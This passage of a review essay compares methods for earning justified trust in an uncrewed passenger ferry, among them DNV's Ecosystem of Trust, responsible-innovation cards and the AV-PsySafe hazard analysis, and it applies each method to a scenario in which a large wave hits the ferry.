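The evidence for the claim is thin, although DNV's interest in it does not make it wrong. The paper contrasts two imagined ferries, one that succeeds because its developers involve residents and regulators early, and one that fails because its developers do not. In another invented story, a man called Bob decides not to board after a friend says she felt unsafe. He reconsiders when a new colleague who helped develop the ferry explains its safety mechanisms. These stories explain the method well but can't show that it works. A real passenger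 might discount a developer's explanation, since F-16 pilots were more likely to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when an engineer did.

A later version of *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (Glomsrud and Bach, 2025) explains that the method came out of the Trondheim ferry project, so the ferry is not an independent test of it either. It repeats the claim that assurance is the only proven way, but it also calls for research into which approaches work best in different situations. If nobody knows that yet, it is too early to say that only one approach works.

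The claim also depends on how broadly one defines assurance. Glomsrud and Bach count experience and skill among the grounds for justified confidence, so nearly anything that gives people good reason to trust a ferry could qualify. If assurance means only that specialists collect evidence and present it to each group, other approaches have at least as much support. For example, the designers of the F-16's crash-avoidance system won pilots over largely by changing when it took control.

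A team needs some form of assurance, because without evidence of how a ferry performs, nobody can tell whether passengers trust it too much or too little. Assurance may not be enough, since people can accept that a system is trustworthy and still refuse to use it. No study appears to have compared projects that used the Ecosystem of Trust with similar projects that did not.

### Responsible innovation and its cards

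Teams using DNV's method assume that the ferry is worth having and work out how people can come to trust it. In responsible innovation, teams also examine whether a project serves a good purpose and who might lose by it. The UK's engineering research council adopted a version with four parts: anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

Anticipating means thinking through the consequences, including unintended ones. For example, a ferry might remove the reason to build a bridge that wheelchair users could have crossed at any hour. Reflecting means questioning the team's own assumptions, such as whether the ferry has to be uncrewed at all. Engaging means involving the people affected, and acting means changing the project in response, because otherwise engaging would waste the participants' time.

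These concerns overlap and have no fixed order, so it is hard to know where to start. *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards* (Portillo, Greenhalgh et al., 2023) presents a deck of 18 cards to help with this. Each card combines one of the four parts with the project's purpose, process, people or product, and has questions to discuss and a few practical suggestions. Extra cards help a group decide on its priorities. A group can go through the whole deck in 20 to 30 minutes.

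The deck's makers ran 12 sessions with an average of 14 people. Doctoral students who used the cards to plan their projects found risks they had not considered. Other users thought some cards were self-evident or too narrow, and objected to the title of one card, "Hard to reach". The sessions worked better with a facilitator, so a ferry company might get less from the deck if its team used the cards without one.

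*Implementing Responsible Research Innovation Prompts and Practice Cards* (2023) describes a project on instantaneous trust in which the team and its industrial partners used the deck to guide a series of discussions. The paper therefore proposes that teams repeat this work in short cycles, much as software developers do in agile development. That would suit the ferry, where people raised crime as a concern before the trial and the difficulty of boarding after using the ferry. A team that discussed the cards only at the beginning could easily have missed the boarding problem.

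The cards have since spread to industry. Responsible AI UK (2025) had eight delivery managers at the technology company Kainos use them in live projects with their teams and clients. Portillo (2024) reports in *Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice Cards* that people had used them at more than 50 events and that the BBC had drawn on them to develop its own toolkit. All 61 people who had completed a survey by then had responded well to the cards.

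The survey comes from the cards' makers and measures whether people liked the cards. Portillo also credits sessions using the cards with changing the course of some publicly funded projects. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns what teams did. But without a comparison to similar projects that did not use the cards, we can't tell whether the teams would have made these changes anyway, or whether the changes improved the projects. The makers warn that using the cards does not complete the work of responsible innovation. For example, a ferry team could agree in a session that wheelchair access matters and still build a ramp that is too steep.

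### Answers about the future

While the cards help a team to question itself, answerability is about whether the people responsible for a system will answer questions from others. Researchers explored its value in four focus groups with members of the public and professionals, covering autonomous systems in health, finance and the public sector, and found that it helps in some contexts. To judge a system trustworthy, people often need answers about what it will do in future and how the organisation has built its values into the system.

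An explanation of a past event may not help people predict what an autonomous system will do or understand the values behind its decisions. If a passenger asks why the ferry stopped, "It detected a kayak" is a good answer. But the passenger may also want to know whether it will stop for a swimmer at night. A question about values might be whether the ferry will leave on time or wait for someone who is slow to board. The company has to decide this in advance, because there will be no crew member to use their judgement.

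The public and the professionals in the focus groups also had different ideas of harm. On the ferry, an engineer might count only injuries, while a passenger might include ten minutes alone with an aggressive stranger. If the company records only injuries, it could truthfully report that the ferry is harmless and still fail to answer the passenger's concern. The researchers also found that UK regulators' expectations were unclear, so a company may not know which questions it will have to answer.

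A ferry company should volunteer important facts as well as answer questions, because people may not know what to ask, as regulators didn't when Cruise briefed them after its accident. The company should also use passengers' questions to learn what else they need to know.

The focus groups are useful evidence of what people say they need, but they do not show that passengers who receive such answers trust a ferry more accurately, or that the ferry becomes safer.

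### Trust spread across many parties

It may also be unclear who should answer a passenger's question. *Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021) reports on a workshop in which 22 experts, mostly from universities, mapped the parties involved in various autonomous systems. It concludes that trust is a "distributed concern", made up of many relationships with different things at stake. One participant described a recommendation program whose users included online marketplaces, lenders, buyers and sellers, who all had to trust the program and often each other.

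The experts connected trust with risk and then with accountability. One cited research suggesting that when something goes wrong with an autonomous system that has a human operator, people blame the operator more. Another pointed out how serious it would be to be held accountable in court for a part of the system you had not known was your responsibility. For the ferry's remote operator, that part might be a software setting that someone else chose.

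A map of the ferry would therefore need to show who makes each decision and who answers for it, as well as who trusts whom. In the Stockholm exercise, participants took the remote operator to be the captain even after the fire brigade came aboard, while responsibility for passengers passed to the rescuers as the passengers boarded the rescue boat. The exercise left unclear where rescue ends and salvage begins. A team would want to settle such questions with the fire brigade before an emergency, because otherwise each side may assume that the other is in charge.

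The workshop's conclusion is plausible and fits most of the earlier cases. For example, after Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, parents, the school district, the regulator and the company's own remote staff wanted different things. But the conclusion summarises expert opinion from an online meeting of about three and a half hours. McGarry does not claim that the maps were complete, and nobody tested whether teams that draw them prevent more problems than teams that don't.

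### AV-PsySafe

AV-PsySafe is the most detailed of these methods. It adapts an existing form of hazard analysis to cover psychological harm, such as anxiety, confusion and loss of trust. The original analysis assumes that accidents can happen even when every part works, because the parts, or the people using them, interact badly. A ferry that correctly stops for a kayak and frightens its passengers would be an example. The developers of AV-PsySafe introduced it in 2025, mainly as a theory. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) refines it for practical use and reports a test by working engineers.

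Engineers begin the analysis by defining the system and the people it affects. They then list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and a safety goal for each hazard. Next, they draw a diagram of who or what controls the vehicle and what information comes back. They use it to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that could cause harm in some circumstances. For each unsafe control action, they write a scenario explaining how it could lead to a loss.

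They also rate each risk for severity, exposure (how often people meet the situation) and how hard it is to control. The published table of ratings follows a simple rule. If severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and difficulty of control from 1 to 3, then

score = severity + exposure + difficulty.

A score of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the most serious. Scores below 7 need only ordinary quality management.

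The severity scale uses health effects as its examples. A raised heart rate is marginal, psychological strain is moderate, and depression or lasting anxiety is critical. This makes a loss of trust hard to rate. A passenger might feel only brief alarm, a marginal health effect, but never use the ferry again, which is serious for a ferry company. A short-term effect also can never score above 8, however often it occurs.

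Three engineers from Route 25, a Portuguese project on self-driving vehicles, tested the method. They had done the project's original analysis of physical safety but had never used this family of methods. They applied it to a component that monitors a self-driving car and hands control back to the driver if, for example, the car exceeds 40 km/h. They identified six possible losses, nine hazards and 14 unsafe control actions. One unsafe control action was switching off the automatic driving without warning, which led to the goal of telling the driver first.

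Sirgabsou and colleagues call this an independent validation. The engineers had not helped write the framework, but Sirgabsou and colleagues wrote the engineers' guide, worksheets and feedback form, reviewed their interim results over three rounds of work, and judged whether the test had succeeded. The test therefore shows that three experienced engineers could complete the analysis with help and thought it useful. A second team analysing the same component separately would show whether different engineers find the same hazards.

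Nobody measured whether the proposed changes made drivers less anxious or their trust more accurate. Sirgabsou and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend studying it next. A ferry team would also have to adapt the worksheets, because the engineers studied a driver who could take the wheel, and the ferry's passengers can't take control.

### When a large wave strikes the ferry

Suppose an uncrewed ferry is carrying ten passengers, one in a wheelchair and one deaf. Halfway across, a large wave from a passing boat hits the ferry from the side. It rolls sharply, stops, holds its position for 40 seconds and then continues. Nobody is hurt, but several passengers are frightened. The table applies each method to this event.

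| Method | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem of Trust | Treat large waves as a crucial moment; test how the ferry handles them; ask passengers and the regulator what they need to know | Tell passengers what is happening, what the ferry will do and how long it should take | Check whether the message helped; look for effects on other parties, such as boat owners facing a new speed limit |
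| Responsible-innovation cards | Discuss whom a wave could harm and which of those people the team has not consulted | Follow the plan; the cards add nothing at this point | Discuss the event using the cards and give someone responsibility for each change |
| Answerability | Publish when the ferry will stop, turn back or cancel a trip, and how it weighs comfort against punctuality | Let passengers ask the operator questions | Explain what the ferry will do next time as well as why it stopped |
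| Map of distributed trust | Agree who watches for waves, who can suspend the service and who answers for that decision | Contact the people on the map | Check that everyone who needed to know about the event heard about it |
| AV-PsySafe | Identify how a sudden stop could cause fear or confusion, and set goals for preventing it | Warn passengers before the ferry stops, if there is time, and tell them when it is over | Compare their reactions with the scenarios and revise the ratings |

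The methods overlap most before the wave hits, when the team is deciding what to prepare. The team might provide a secure place for the wheelchair user to park the chair and a screen that shows every announcement for the deaf passenger. The cards or the DNV method could prompt the team to think of both passengers, but the team would learn more by inviting them onto the ferry in rough water, with staff present, and asking them what went wrong.

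Glomsrud and Bach imagine a remote operator who tells passengers during the wave that the waves are normal, that the ride will soon be calmer and that the operator has full control. All of this is true in their story, but a real wave might have damaged a thruster or cut the connection to shore. A recorded message saying that everything was normal would then encourage over-trust when passengers most needed to be careful. A safer message is "We have stopped because of a wave. Please hold on to the rail. An operator is checking the ferry", provided that the system plays it only after an operator has responded. If nobody responds, the ferry needs a message telling passengers how to call for help.

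The operator also has to notice the wave. An operator on shore cannot feel the ferry roll, so a motion sensor could sound an alarm in the control room and bring up the deck camera feed. This would also help an operator responsible for several ferries. The alarm should not sound for every passing boat, or operators may come to ignore it, as staff at Duke's hospital ignored the pop-ups.

An AV-PsySafe analysis could rate the risk of fright before anyone designed the message. The team might give it a severity of 1, because the fear passes quickly, an exposure of 4, because boats pass every day, and a difficulty of 3, because passengers cannot get off. These add up to 8, which is level B. If the engineers thought a clear message would reduce the difficulty to 2, the risk would fall to level A. But the rating would fall as soon as they made that judgement, even if the loudspeaker was too quiet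 to hear.

After the wave, the team should therefore ask passengers what they heard and what they thought was happening, and look at what they did. If regular passengers have stopped holding the rail, the messages may have reassured them too much. The map and answerability are more useful for people who were not on board. A parent who hears about the incident may want to know whether a school group can still use the ferry on a windy day, and someone with the authority to cancel the trip should answer.

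A ferry company could also test part of this with an experiment. Large waves are too irregular for one, but the ferry stops for other boats much more often. The company could randomly choose days on which passengers hear an explanation of each stop, then compare passengers' answers on days with and without explanations. If 80 per cent of passengers understood the stop without an explanation and 90 per cent did with one, about 200 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The company would need somewhat more because people on the same trip influence each other, but recruiting them looks feasible, since the 2022 trial carried more than 1,500 passengers in three weeks. The company would also want to know who rode again. Recording this through tickets could bring back the privacy problem, so it might have to ask passengers a few weeks later instead.
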